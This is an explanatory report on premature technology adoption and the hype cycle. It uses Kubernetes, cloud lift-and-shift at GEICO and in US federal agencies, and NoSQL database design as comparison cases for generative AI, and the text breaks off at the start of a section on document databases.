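# Technology hype and premature adoption: cloud migration, NoSQL databases, big-data clusters and Kubernetes as comparison cases for generative AI

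## What hype cycles and premature adoption are

Premature adoption means taking up a technology before having the problem it solves, or before having the skills and processes to use it well. Business computing has many examples because tools that made sense at a famous company tend to spread to firms with quite different needs. Between about 2008 and 2022, this happened with rented "cloud" computing, NoSQL databases, the big-data system Hadoop, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. All four solved real problems for some adopters. A Rutgers University lecturer's course notes list two decades or more of such waves, with "AI for everything" as the current one. People disagree about whether generative AI (software that produces text, images and code) belongs on that list, and the earlier cases are the main evidence they cite.

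This report uses several computing terms. A *server* is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as sending a web page to a phone. A *data centre* is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and network connections they need. In a *public cloud*, a company such as Amazon rents out servers in its own data centres to anyone, usually for as long as the customer uses them. A *database* is a program that stores information in an organised way so that many people or programs can look it up and change it. A *cluster* is a group of servers that work together on one job or are controlled as one system.

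### An archive and its cluster

Kubernetes came from Google, a "hyperscaler", or company that runs computing at the largest scale. It was inspired by Borg, the system that manages Google's own clusters. Rickard (2022), in *Google Infra For Everyone Else in 2022*, recalls that around 2016 a number of start-ups were promoting "Google Infrastructure for Everyone Else", with Kubernetes first on the list.

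In mid-2021, the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the records of the Rockefeller family and several foundations, decided to test a version of Kubernetes that Amazon partly manages for its customers. The center's *Choosing Kubernetes* describes a plan to try it with three applications for about seven months before committing. The trial took almost two years. By the end, the team had put two applications on a cluster with two worker machines. It then dropped the project, for reasons given in the center's *Not Choosing Kubernetes*.

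The archive had only about ten containers to run (a container is a package holding a program and what it needs to run). Some of its applications did only a few minutes of work a day or a month, so they did not need to be in a cluster around the clock. The team had expected that two or three people could look after the system, but none of them had used Kubernetes before. They had also hoped to spend less time on maintenance, but instead of managing rented servers they now had to manage a cluster. The team had not been foolish, and the software worked as designed. The post states explicitly that it is not a complaint about Kubernetes.

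### The hype cycle

The usual picture of how enthusiasm for a technology rises and falls is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn introduced in January 1995 in a report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Fenn was an analyst at Gartner, a firm that sells technology research and advice to businesses. According to the *hype cycle* entry in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, Fenn drew on Howard Fosdick, who had already coined "hype curve". In the system administrator and writer David Gerard's summary, Fosdick argued in a 1992 magazine article that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is of any use to a company's computing department.

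Fenn's curve has five phases. The first is the *innovation trigger*, when a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release draws attention to a technology, typically while only laboratory prototypes exist. Attention then climbs to the *peak of inflated expectations*. The products on sale during the climb are expensive and awkward to use. Bluetooth headsets, for example, cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5 (*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, 2003). At the peak, success stories circulate, often alongside what Gartner calls "scores of failures", and most companies look into the technology without acting.

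The *trough of disillusionment* comes next. Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest apart from a few cautionary tales, and weaker suppliers merge or close while the survivors improve their products. On the *slope of enlightenment*, a wider range of firms learns through use where the technology helps and what it costs them. The *plateau of productivity* is mainstream use. Linden and Fenn say it begins when roughly 30 per cent of the intended users have adopted the technology or are adopting it, compared with often well under 5 per cent at the start of the slope. The plateau's height depends on whether the technology suits many buyers or only a niche. They estimate that most technologies take five to eight years to complete the cycle, though some take two decades.

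The height of this curve represents people's expectations of a technology, not how many people use it or how well it works. In 2003 Gartner still labelled the vertical axis "visibility". Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, says in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that visibility came to look like a mere symptom, and that the most accurate name for the axis would be "future expected value", meaning what people believe the technology will one day be worth.

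Linden and Fenn draw separate curves for a technology's adoption and its performance, and both normally take off after the hype has peaked. At the peak, almost nobody has adopted the technology, though there are exceptions, such as instant messaging and text messages, which spread before or during their peak. A technology can therefore fall out of favour while its use is growing, so a slump in press coverage is poor evidence that adopters are leaving.

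The separation is less clear than the labels make it look. Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise mostly to media speculation and the second mostly to better products and growing adoption. Gerard objects that the curve measures one thing before the trough and another after it. Gartner's analysts decide a technology's position by consensus, using signs such as share prices, media mentions and questions from clients. By Raskino's count, only about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks ever reach the plateau, so the curve's upward slope after the trough does not mean that a given technology will recover.

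### Ahead of need and ahead of capability

The hype cycle describes how enthusiastic a whole market is about a technology, while premature adoption means that a particular adopter took it up too early. The two need not coincide. A firm with an urgent problem and good engineers may do well to buy at the peak, while a firm without the problem will be too early even on the plateau. Linden and Fenn similarly advise against investing in a technology because others are excited about it, or ignoring it because others are disappointed.

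An adopter is *ahead of need* when it does not yet have the problem that the technology solves. In *You Are Not Google*, Nova describes a student whose company had built its systems around Kafka, software for recording and passing on very large streams of messages. The company handled a few dozen high-value transactions a day, perhaps a few hundred on a good day. Even three hundred a day is about one every five minutes, and Nova remarks that a person with a pen and a physical book could have kept up. Nova contrasts this company with Amazon, which had around 7,800 employees and more than $3 billion in sales by the time it decided to split its software into separate services.

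An adopter is *ahead of capability* when the problem is real but the people and processes are not ready. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, had a real need when it turned to Kubernetes around 2015, because it was outgrowing its four racks of equipment. But *Navigating the Kubernetes Odyssey* (Benencia, 2024) describes a small team so busy with migrations and repairs that it stopped updating the cluster, which stayed on version 1.5 while the current version reached 1.13. Kubernetes was also young, and the company had to write its own tool for releasing software, which sometimes crashed when it read a programmer's note about a change. The team built a second cluster to replace the first, but fell behind on that one too. The second cluster was limited to 256 machines and already had more than 200 in use when the engineers began another move. Benencia writes that some organisations can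 upgrade and move whole clusters without trouble if they have the necessary maturity, but that ThousandEyes "certainly didn't" have it.

ThousandEyes's Kubernetes clusters kept serving customers, and the last migration moved hundreds of workloads belonging to more than twenty teams. But adopting Kubernetes early meant years of repeated work. Premature adoption is therefore not necessarily a mistake. An early adopter may benefit overall, but any assessment of the decision should include the extra work that came from adopting early.

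The two kinds of premature adoption call for different remedies. Training would not have helped Nova's student, whose company needed a simpler tool. A simpler tool might not have handled the load at ThousandEyes, where more staff or better products from suppliers would have helped a good deal. The Rockefeller Archive Center was early in both ways, since it had ten containers and no experience. It could probably have gained the experience and still not had a worthwhile project.

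Need is also the easier of the two to check beforehand, because anyone can count transactions. The archive's staff had assumed that their methods of testing and releasing software were mature enough for Kubernetes, and they learned otherwise only from the trial. Linden and Fenn similarly noted in 2003 that a company may be better able to deploy a technology than to manage it, so the technology can sit at one point on Gartner's chart for people who write software and at another for people who keep it running.

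Expected growth can justify adopting a larger system before it is needed, if that growth is likely and the simpler system could not handle it. A company that expects ten times the traffic next year may be right to install the larger system now, particularly if switching later would be slow and dangerous. Early adoption is not justified on these grounds when the growth is only a hope or the simpler system has plenty of spare capacity. A business that handles one transaction every five minutes can grow a thousandfold and still need to handle only three or four a second.

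### Three questions for each case

For each of the technologies that follow, and for generative AI after them, the same questions help to separate a poor tool from a poor match:

- What problem did its makers build the technology to solve?
- Did the adopter have that problem?
- Could the adopter make the changes that the technology required?

The lecturer at Rutgers gives students a longer list of similar questions, including what burdens a tool introduces, which failures it hides and whether the team can operate it under stress.

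The makers of Kubernetes wanted to run many containers on many machines, and the archive had few of either. To use the system properly, the archive would have had to rework its scripts for releasing software, perhaps replace some of the tools around them, and learn a kind of networking that its staff found finicky, all with two or three people who had other duties. ThousandEyes did have the problem Kubernetes was meant to solve, and could make the necessary changes slowly and at some expense. These answers can change, since a firm may grow into the problem and suppliers may take over some of the hard parts, so each answer needs a date.

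### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on premature adoption comes from engineers who wrote about their own projects, and they are not a random sample. Most abandoned projects leave no public trace. The people who do write tend to have a clear lesson to offer and an employer who does not mind, and essayists looking for an example naturally choose a startling one. Formal research does not fill the gap. Su, Li and Taibi reviewed organisations that had split a program into many small services and then merged them again, but they had four cases, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026).

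Academic journals also filter which results readers see. Publication bias is the failure to publish a study because of what it found, and *Publication Bias* (2021) cites a review by Jørgensen and colleagues of 150 randomly chosen software engineering experiments as evidence that the bias is substantial in that field. This is one reason engineers' blogs are still worth reading. *Retrieving and mining professional experience of software practice from grey literature* (2020) argues that such writing can make up for disappointing results that never reach a journal, and that it supplies context experiments often lack, such as how, why and for whom a tool worked.

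Success stories are also selectively reported. CNCF's *Nav*, published by the foundation that hosts and promotes Kubernetes, describes how a team of four at the start-up Nav got Kubernetes running in six months, moved 25 small services and one large program onto it in another six, and halved the company's infrastructure costs. Four people at Nav managed what the archive's two or three could not, which suggests that team size alone does not determine whether an adoption succeeds, but Nav also had 50 engineers to serve and far more software to run. Cases like these are good evidence of how an adoption goes well or badly, but not of how often either happens.

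Surveys do give frequencies, but many come from companies that sell the remedy. Broadcom, for example, owns VMware, whose software lets an organisation run a private cloud, meaning cloud-style computing on hardware reserved for itself. VMware's *Private Cloud Outlook 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,800 senior IT decision-makers, reports that 83 per cent of enterprises are considering moving work from public to private cloud and that 50 per cent have already moved at least some.

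The numbers may be accurate and still mislead. A company can consider a move without committing to it, and one that has moved a single small application out of a thousand counts in the 50 per cent. Neither figure measures the share of computing that has left the public cloud, or how much arrived there in the same year. The wording also changes between reports. Redmond Channel Partner's *Broadcom survey points to private cloud* (2026) describes the 83 per cent as companies that are "considering or have already repatriated", which is a different group. A seller's survey deserves most trust where its finding goes against the seller's interest, and some where respondents report what they did instead of what they are considering. The same caution applies to Gartner, which reserves its Hype Cycle research for paying clients and so has a commercial interest in the idea that hype follows a pattern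 an expert can read.

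## Moving old applications to the cloud unchanged

Many organisations that moved to the cloud already had hundreds of applications, some decades old, running in their own data centres. The quickest way to move an application was to copy it onto a rented server with as few changes as possible, which is known as lift-and-shift. Rewriting it first would have taken longer and cost more, and the copy still did what the original did. But many of the cloud's benefits depended on using computers differently, so organisations did not get them by copying an application unchanged.

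### What an unchanged application leaves unused

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cloud computing by five characteristics. DORA, a research programme run by Google that studies how organisations build and operate software, uses them to judge whether a firm has a cloud in more than name:

- *On-demand self-service*: customers can start a server or add storage themselves, without waiting for anyone at the provider.
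- *Broad network access*: people can reach the service from ordinary devices such as phones and laptops.
- *Resource pooling*: the provider serves many customers from one stock of machines and reassigns capacity among them as demand moves.
- *Rapid elasticity*: customers can add capacity quickly when demand rises and give it back when demand falls.
- *Measured service*: the provider meters what each customer uses, and normally bills for that amount.

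An old business application is often a single program on one large server, chosen years ago to handle the busiest hour of the year. After a lift-and-shift, it runs on a rented server of about the same size. It usually cannot use elasticity, because it cannot share its work with a second copy of itself. For example, it may keep a customer's half-finished order in its own memory, where another copy could not find it. Resource pooling lowers costs when cloud customers release capacity they are not using, but the owner of this application never releases any. Measured service even works against the owner, who pays for the server all night whether or not anyone is using it.

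Moving an old application to the cloud changes network access little, because staff could normally already reach it over a network. Access can get worse if the application moves but its database doesn't, because every lookup then has to travel between two buildings.

Self-service depends more on a company's procedures than on the application it moves. DORA describes firms that pay for cloud services but still make their programmers file a request and wait days for a server. DORA argues that these firms don't have a cloud by NIST's definition.

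### A worked example

Elasticity usually affects the bill most. Suppose an application needs 16 processor cores at its busiest and 4 on average, and that a core costs 2 units an hour in the cloud and 1 unit an hour if the company owns it. Owning enough cores for the busiest periods costs the company 16 units an hour, because it pays for idle cores too.

| Arrangement | Cores paid for, on average | Cost per hour |
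|---|---|---|
| Owned servers | 16 | 16 |
| Cloud, application unchanged | 16 | 32 |
| Cloud, unchanged but switched off 12 hours a day | 8 | 16 |
| Cloud, fully elastic | 4 | 8 |

Moving the application unchanged doubles its cost, but if it can grow and shrink exactly with demand, moving it halves the cost. In general, a fully elastic application is cheaper in the cloud when the price ratio (here 2) is smaller than the ratio of peak to average demand (here 4). A perfectly steady load has a peak-to-average ratio of 1, so owning is cheaper if the cloud charges any premium.

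The approach in the third row can be done with a timer, without rewriting the application, but it works only if nobody needs the application at night. Most real applications fall between the second and fourth rows. The price of an owned core also has to include electricity, space, repairs and staff, which companies easily undercount.

Redesign costs money as well. Suppose the owned servers cost $160,000 a year, so the unchanged cloud version costs $320,000 and the elastic version $80,000, and the redesign costs $400,000. A company still in its own data centre would save $80,000 a year by redesigning and moving, and would recover the cost in five years. A company that had already moved the application unchanged would save $240,000 a year and recover the cost in 20 months. However, $160,000 of that yearly saving only reverses the increase caused by the move, so the shorter payback period makes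 "move now, modernise later" look better than it is.

### GEICO goes in and comes back

GEICO, a large American car insurer, has described its experience with the cloud in unusual detail. Jander (2024), in *GEICO Shows the Way to Repatriation*, quotes Sahid Jaffa, who led hardware and storage engineering there. He said the company went "all in on the public cloud" because its infrastructure was ageing and unreliable and it wanted to modernise. The move began in 2013, according to the technology news site The Stack, though Jander gives 2014. GEICO had more than 600 applications to deal with.

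By 2020 about 80 per cent of the company's workloads were in public clouds. By 2021 it was using eight providers and spending over $300 million a year. Half of that went to one provider, which ran more than 200,000 cores for the company, according to The Stack's *$300 million cloud bill triggered a rethink*.

Rebecca Weekly, the vice-president in charge of GEICO's infrastructure, told The Stack in 2024 that ten years into the move the company still had not migrated everything and that its "bills went up 2.5X". Some retellings misreport this as 2.5 times over budget, but a bill can rise that much and still be within budget. *How GEICO lowered its $300M cloud spend*, an account by the supplier HashiCorp, puts costs in 2022 at three times their earlier level. Neither figure isolates the effect of moving to the cloud. GEICO's data presumably grew a good deal over the decade, so some of the increase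 would have happened in its own data centres too. While the migration was unfinished, GEICO was also paying for both its data centres and the cloud.

Reliability fell as well. HashiCorp reports that GEICO lost "two 9s" of availability, which means a hundred times as much downtime. A drop from 99.99 to 99 per cent, for example, raises outages from under an hour a year to more than three and a half days. Weekly blames the way the company had spread its data and methods across suppliers, which left it "at the cumulative mercy of our clouds". If answering a customer requires three independent systems and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time, all three are available together only about 99.7 per cent of the time, so outages roughly triple. Some of GEICO's cloud applications also still had to call back to databases in the company's own buildings.

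The Stack attributes the result partly to lift-and-shift, and Weekly agrees that running old applications in the cloud is "prohibitively expensive". But there were other causes. GEICO stores an enormous amount of data, some of which state regulators require it to keep, and Weekly names storage as one of the most expensive things to rent. The amount of stored data does not fall when usage does, so redesigning the applications would not have saved much on storage. The company also had old systems that did not exchange data with one another before the move, and it still had them in May 2023. Ajit Jain, who runs Berkshire's insurance business, put the number at more than 600 then and hoped to reduce it to 15 or 16. Weekly joined later to lead the rebuilding, and so has some reason to describe the earlier effort unfavorably.

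AMI's *The New Frontier* (2024), a blog post from a firmware supplier, says that GEICO decided in 2023 to move back from the public cloud. GEICO began building a private cloud on servers that follow designs from the Open Compute Project, a non-profit that publishes hardware specifications anyone can use. It runs the servers with open-source software, including Kubernetes. It had also considered branded servers, but found that each manufacturer's machines came with their own management tools and update schedules.

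In October 2025 GEICO reported that it had more than 1,000 of these servers in two new facilities. According to The Stack, it put the saving at 50 per cent per core and more than 60 per cent per gigabyte of storage. A later interview in The Stack shows that the comparison is with both what GEICO was then paying its cloud providers and the branded systems it had used before. GEICO's engineers say they modelled several years of costs, including power, building space, support and depreciation, and tested how the result changed with energy prices and server use. That is more careful than most comparisons companies publish, but it is still GEICO's own estimate of unit costs, and it does not show what the company spent on moving to the cloud and back.

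The return also required skills the company did not have. Its engineers had to automate firmware updates from scratch (firmware is the low-level software inside each server), and they had to design a mixed power supply because ordinary network switches would not plug into the new racks. They warn other companies to expect to hire firmware and hardware engineers that customers of branded manufacturers would not need. Most firms could not do what an insurer with $39.6 billion in revenue can, and for them the more realistic alternative to the cloud would be ordinary servers in another company's building.

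HashiCorp, which sells GEICO some of the security software involved, says that by 2026 GEICO was midway through a five-year overhaul and had lowered the cost of serving customers. GEICO aims to bring back at least half of its cloud workloads by 2029, but does not plan to leave the public cloud entirely. Its engineers said at QCon San Francisco that they were building one set of software to run in both public and private clouds, so that they could put each workload wherever cost and speed were best. They were also reducing six facilities to three.

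GEICO had a real need to move to the cloud in 2013, because its old data centres were expensive and unreliable. But the move was early in that GEICO lacked the consistent data, common standards and redesigned applications needed to use the cloud well.

### What DORA's surveys found

DORA, which surveys many organisations, found in 2019 that only 29 per cent of respondents who said they had adopted the cloud agreed that they met all five of NIST's characteristics of cloud computing. The best-performing teams, which release software often and repair failures fast, were more than 23 times as likely to meet all five as the worst-performing teams. Respondents who met all five were also 2.6 times as likely to be able to estimate accurately what their software cost to run.

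DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* found that teams on the public cloud did substantially worse at delivering software, and had substantially less reliable services, unless they also had flexible infrastructure. DORA measures flexibility by NIST's characteristics of cloud computing. It attributes the worse results to many companies using the cloud just as they used their own data centres, while also having to deal with a new and complicated environment.

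In the same survey, however, public cloud users reported much higher organisational performance, meaning more customers, profit and market share, and less burnout. In DORA's statistical model, public cloud use was linked to organisational performance only through flexibility. The following year DORA (2024) warned that moving without that flexibility might do more harm than staying put. It advised that organisations unwilling to transform an application radically "may be better off staying in the data center". DORA also warns executives against rewarding the number of applications moved.

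These findings are correlations, although DORA often writes that one thing "leads to" another. Skilled engineers may account for both a company's flexible infrastructure and its good results. Companies whose systems were already troubled may have been more willing to move them to the cloud. DORA thinks the poor results probably come from teams that have only recently moved, and some of those teams may have improved since. Some inflexible cloud applications may also be new ones built that way, rather than old ones moved unchanged.

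Google sells cloud services, so the warning that many customers do worse after moving goes against its interest. The proposed remedy serves that interest, because customers who redesign their applications around cloud features tend to use more of those features and find it harder to leave. That is a reason to be cautious about the size of the promised benefit, such as the 30 per cent higher organisational performance that DORA associates with flexible infrastructure.

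### Cloud First and Cloud Smart

Vivek Kundra, then the US government's chief information officer, announced a "Cloud First" policy in *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management* (Kundra, 2010). Agencies had to choose a cloud service for new systems whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. Each agency also had three months to name three services that it "must move", with one to be moved within 12 months and the other two within 18.

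Kundra's main argument was elasticity, the cloud's ability to add or remove computing capacity as demand changes. A company that let people make their own videos went from 25,000 users to more than 250,000 in three days, and increased its rented virtual machines from 50 to 4,000 to keep up. (A *virtual machine* is a computer imitated in software, so that several can share one physical server.) The government's own example was "Cash for Clunkers", a 2009 scheme that gave car buyers a rebate for trading in old vehicles. Officials had prepared for 250,000 transactions in an ordinary data centre, but the scheme eventually processed about 690,000. Demand overwhelmed the system within three days, and it took more than a month to stabilise.

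These were good examples of what the cloud is for, but they were not typical of the systems agencies had to move. A payroll system, for example, has a fairly predictable load. Even for Cash for Clunkers, extra servers would have helped only if its software, a customised commercial package, could have spread its work across them. Kundra's plan asked agencies to retire the old systems that the cloud versions replaced, but it measured progress by services moved and deadlines met.

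The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 migration plans from seven agencies in 2012. Nineteen lacked at least one required element, such as costs or performance goals, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026). Two years later, the same agencies had not assessed about two-thirds of their IT investments for the cloud, though the rules required it.

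Agencies had difficulty measuring how much they saved. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019), 13 of 16 agencies reported saving a total of $291 million, when the government was spending about $90 billion a year on IT. The true savings were probably larger, because agencies had no consistent way of tracking them and had to collect the numbers specially for GAO. Officials at 15 of the 16 agencies also reported other significant benefits, including better service to the public. GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal IT policy, require agencies to report cloud savings every quarter. The Office said in March 2024 that it did not intend to, and the recommendation was still open in November 2025, although most of the agencies had set up their own tracking.

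In June 2019 the government replaced Cloud First with "Cloud Smart". The Office of Management and Budget's *From Cloud First to Cloud Smart* told agencies to look for whatever suited their needs, "cloud or otherwise", and not to build their plans around expected savings. It also asked them to weigh the long-term inefficiency of moving applications "as-is" against the immediate cost of modernising or replacing them. The 2010 deadlines had encouraged agencies to skip this comparison.

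GAO's report of June 2026 suggests that costs were still hard to control. Officials at 17 of the 24 agencies it interviewed said that controlling cloud costs required changes in how they managed IT. At the Department of Commerce, the resources an application had used in the old data centre did not directly match what it needed in the cloud, which left budgets very uncertain for the first few years. The department could not switch off an important system when money ran short. Energy Department officials had trouble with the charges for moving data in and out of the cloud. An agency that used to buy servers every few years now gets a bill that varies with use, and somebody has to monitor it constantly. The Department of Labor, however, found that paying only for what it needed gave it better control of its budget.

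The agencies that did start monitoring their cloud use saved money quickly. The Army began finding idle virtual machines and turning them off, and one of its divisions reported saving $11.3 million and avoiding another $15.3 million in costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported savings of about 40 per cent a year after it committed to some capacity in advance for a lower price and scheduled machines to switch off. Switching off unused machines works like the timer in the worked example, and none of these measures required new applications. However, the savings are presumably measured against the agencies' earlier cloud bills. An agency whose bill doubled when it moved would still pay 20 per cent more than before the move, even after a 40 per cent cut.

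### Overruns and waste

Private companies also had trouble, and the most widely quoted figures for them come from firms that sell help with cloud migration. In 2021 McKinsey surveyed nearly 450 chief information officers and other technology decision-makers. The average company was spending 14 per cent more on its migration each year than it had planned, and 38 per cent of companies were running more than three months late. Only 15 per cent had moved over 60 per cent of their computing spending to the cloud on time.

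One global drug company, which McKinsey does not name, met only 40 per cent of its first-year target. It was more than nine months behind schedule and was spending 50 per cent more than it had budgeted, even after halving the programme's scope. Another drug company had given almost all the work to contractors paid by the hour, who had little reason to hurry.

The 14 per cent overrun reflects planning more than the cloud, since large IT projects of all kinds often exceed their budgets. A project that runs 14 per cent over can still be well worth doing. The figure also excludes the cost of running applications in the cloud after the move. McKinsey advises companies on such programmes, and its article presents more than $100 billion of expected waste alongside $1 trillion of value that the cloud could create, which is likely to interest executives in hiring advisers. The survey answers may still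 be sound, but the global totals are extrapolations and deserve less weight.

The usual figure for cloud waste comes from Flexera, which sells software for finding and cutting it. Flexera (2026) reported that organisations were wasting 29 per cent of their cloud spending, and blamed the growth of AI workloads for the first increase in five years. The 29 per cent is the respondents' guess. According to TechInformed, Flexera asked 753 people who buy or use cloud services how much of their own organisation's spending on rented infrastructure and software platforms was avoidable or brought no useful value.

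Guesses by people who see the bills have some value, particularly when answers to the same question change over time. The earlier decline may mean that organisations learned to manage the cloud, or that they grew more confident that they had. The figure does not show how much of the waste comes from old applications that nobody redesigned. More than half of the organisations in the survey still relied on paying the full hourly price, although providers offer discounts to customers who commit in advance. An organisation with a constant load could save money by making that commitment, without changing the application.

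### When moving unchanged made sense

DORA's 2023 report partly defends lift-and-shift, calling it potentially "a great first step" as long as the organisation then redesigns what it moved. An application already in the cloud can adopt the provider's databases, backups and monitoring gradually, and staff can learn the new environment before they have to rewrite anything for it. But once the move has formally succeeded, the redesign has to compete with everything else for money. GEICO, for example, was still running old applications in the cloud ten years on.

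Moving an application unchanged is easier to justify when the alternative is paying for a new data centre, because the lease on the old one is about to end or its cooling and servers are wearing out. The University of California, Irvine faced ageing equipment and rising maintenance costs, and moved more than 900 virtual machines to the cloud. EDUCAUSE's *Powered by the Cloud* (2026), a conference abstract, estimates that this avoided $10 million in equipment and maintenance. Whether the university saved money overall depends on how much it paid for the cloud over the same years. Still, it is reasonable to count the avoided spending when making the decision, because an old data centre that needs $10 million of work is no longer a cheap option. A company that will retire an application in two years may also be right to move it unchanged, since it would never earn back the cost of a redesign.

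Some companies gained more directly. McKinsey describes a restaurant chain that had already moved its ordering system to the cloud when the pandemic raised its online orders from 50,000 a day to 400,000. McKinsey judges that the old infrastructure could not have handled the increase. A clothing retailer replaced its home-built online shop with a rented one so that it could enter several countries at once, and its international revenue grew by more than 30 per cent a year. Neither company was mainly trying to run the same software for less money.

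Cloud spending has kept growing despite the complaints. GAO puts federal spending on cloud contracts at over $10 billion a year, up from $2.3 billion a decade earlier, though these figures are approximate because it found the government's contract records too imprecise for an exact total. In Flexera's survey, 76 per cent of large enterprises spend more than $5 million a month on cloud services. This growth counts against the idea that companies are leaving the cloud in large numbers, but it doesn't prove that customers are getting good value, since leaving is expensive and some may feel stuck.

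37signals, which makes the project-management tool Basecamp, did leave the cloud. Jander names it and GEICO as companies that reported dramatic savings from moving back to their own hardware. 37signals co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson has argued that renting suits customers with very small applications or wildly varying load, and that an established company with steady growth has neither. In terms of the worked example, a business that uses 5 cores at peak and 4 on average has a peak-to-average ratio of 1.25. At twice the price per core, even a perfectly elastic version of its application would cost 8 units an hour in the cloud, against 5 on owned servers. Redesigning the application would not make the move cheaper than owning servers, because there is hardly any idle capacity to give back.

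The argument for owning servers no longer holds when load varies widely, growth is unpredictable or the firm is very small. A ticket seller that needs 100 cores for one hour a week and 2 for the rest averages about 2.6, so it would be foolish to own 100. A start-up that cannot tell whether it will have a thousand users next year or a million is better off renting than buying servers based on a guess. A firm that needs only half a server would still need someone to look after it, whereas 37signals already had people who knew how to run its software. A company with a steady load in one application and a wildly variable one in another can sensibly own servers for the first and rent them for the second.

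## NoSQL databases

Renting more servers helps an application only if its database can use them. In the 2000s most business applications kept their data in a *relational database*, which stores data in linked tables that programs normally read and change using the language SQL. It usually ran on one server, and an owner who needed more capacity bought a bigger one. Google and Amazon needed far more capacity than any single server had, so each wrote a database that spread data over many ordinary machines and left out features that are hard to provide that way. Other developers copied the designs, and these databases became known as "NoSQL".

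The features they left out were mainly these:

- A *join* combines records from two tables, such as an order and the customer who placed it.
- A *secondary index* is an extra sorted list for finding records by something other than their main key, such as finding a customer by email address when the table is sorted by customer number.
- A *transaction* is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do, even when machines fail or several people act at once. A bank uses one to take money out of one account and put it into another.

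These are fairly easy to provide on one machine but hard on many. Suppose a hundred servers share a customer table sorted by customer number. A secondary index by email address has a different order, so a customer's record and index entry will usually sit on different servers. Adding a customer then means changing two servers together. If the index update fails, the customer exists but nobody can find them by email. A database without transactions that work across machines will therefore struggle to offer reliable secondary indexes.

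### What Bigtable and Dynamo gave up

*Bigtable* (Chang, Dean and colleagues, 2006) reports that one table of crawled web pages in Google's system of that name held 800 terabytes, and that 14 busy clusters, with 8,069 servers between them, handled more than 1.2 million requests a second. Bigtable stored data in rows sorted by key. A change to one row either happened completely or not at all, but Bigtable had no joins and no transactions across rows, and secondary indexes were only planned.

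Google's engineers had planned to include general transactions in Bigtable but put them off because nobody needed them immediately. Once many applications were running, the engineers found that most needed to change only one row at a time. Google's Personalized Search, for example, stored all of a user's searches and clicks in a single row, so it rarely mattered whether two rows changed together. Engineers who asked for transactions across rows mostly wanted them to maintain secondary indexes.

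Amazon's system, Dynamo, was simpler still. *Amazon's Dynamo* (All Things Distributed, 2007) explains that many of the company's services only stored and retrieved items by key. For those services, a relational database was expensive and provided features they did not use. Dynamo could change only one item at a time, and the items were usually smaller than a megabyte. In return, it was fast and highly available. The shopping cart service used it to handle tens of millions of requests in one day, which led to more than 3 million checkouts.

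Amazon wanted customers to be able to add things to their carts even while a tornado was destroying a data centre. Dynamo therefore accepted changes even when it could not reach the latest version of the cart, and the cart service merged the versions afterwards. Suppose a customer deletes a lamp from one copy of a cart and then, after a failure, adds a pen to another copy that still has the lamp. The merged cart contains both the pen and the deleted lamp. Amazon accepted this because the merge never lost an addition. The customer can delete the lamp again, but might not notice if the pen were missing.

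This worked because Amazon's programmers could write a sensible way to merge two versions of a shopping cart. There is no equally harmless way to merge two versions of a bank balance.

### When the network splits

Keeping several copies of the data protects it against failures, but the copies can end up different. Suppose a shop keeps a copy of its stock records on each of two servers, one in London and one in New York, and both show one item left. The connection between the servers fails, and a customer in each city tries to buy the item.

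When a shop has one item left and its two servers lose contact, each server can refuse to sell the item or sell it based on its own records. Refusing keeps the records correct but turns a customer away, which puts consistency ahead of availability. If both servers go ahead, both customers are served, but the shop has sold an item it doesn't have. Better software cannot remove this choice, because neither server can check whether the other has sold the item.

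When the connection returns, both servers show a stock of zero. Many databases settle differences by keeping the most recent value, a rule called "last write wins". Here both values are zero, so the copies agree and the stock record does not show the double sale. This outcome satisfies *eventual consistency*, which guarantees only that copies will agree at some later time if updates stop. If the shop had instead stored each sale as a separate record, the merged data would show two sales of one item, and the staff would know that they owed one customer an apology.

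Risking the double sale can be quite reasonable. Suppose the connection is down for 30 minutes, the shop normally takes 20 orders a minute, and each order earns $10. Refusing every order would cost the shop up to $6,000. If accepting them means overselling five items, and each apology costs $50, the shop loses $250. A bank or a theatre selling numbered seats would probably choose differently.

A small shop with its database on one server doesn't have to choose between keeping copies of its data consistent and keeping them available, because it has only one copy. If the server fails, the shop can't make sales until a replacement is running, but for many small businesses that is a good tradeoff.

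### Counting copies

Databases that keep several copies (N) of the data often let the customer choose how many copies must confirm a write before it counts as successful (W) and how many are consulted on each read (R). The table shows what happens with three copies.

| W | R | Chance of missing a write that only W copies have | Failed copies a write can tolerate | Failed copies a read can tolerate |
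|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 in 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, a write might reach only copy A before the database reports success. A read from copy B or C at that moment returns the old value. Databases normally send every write to all the copies, so B and C may be out of date for only milliseconds, but it can be much longer when something has failed.

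The stale reads disappear when R + W is greater than N. Because there are only N copies, the copies written and the copies read must then overlap. At least one copy in every read therefore has the newest value, and the database can recognise it by its version number. According to the Dynamo paper, several of Amazon's services used N = 3 and R = W = 2. If the shop keeps its data on three servers with W = 2, the side with two servers can keep selling during a network split, and only customers connected to the third are turned away.

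In Dynamo, if a copy's usual server was down, a stand-in server could take the write, and a later read might not query the stand-in. With this arrangement, which All Things Distributed calls a "sloppy quorum", the overlap is no longer guaranteed. Even when the overlap holds, two customers can both read an up-to-date "1 left" at the same instant, and both can then write "0". Preventing that requires a transaction, or a single operation that subtracts one only if the count is above zero.

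### One author, thousands of documents

Dropping joins causes a different problem. MongoDB, the most popular *document database*, stores each record as a document of named fields, which can contain lists and nested documents. Such documents are usually written in JSON. A newspaper could store an article as one document with its headline, text, pictures and author's name, and fetch it all in one lookup.

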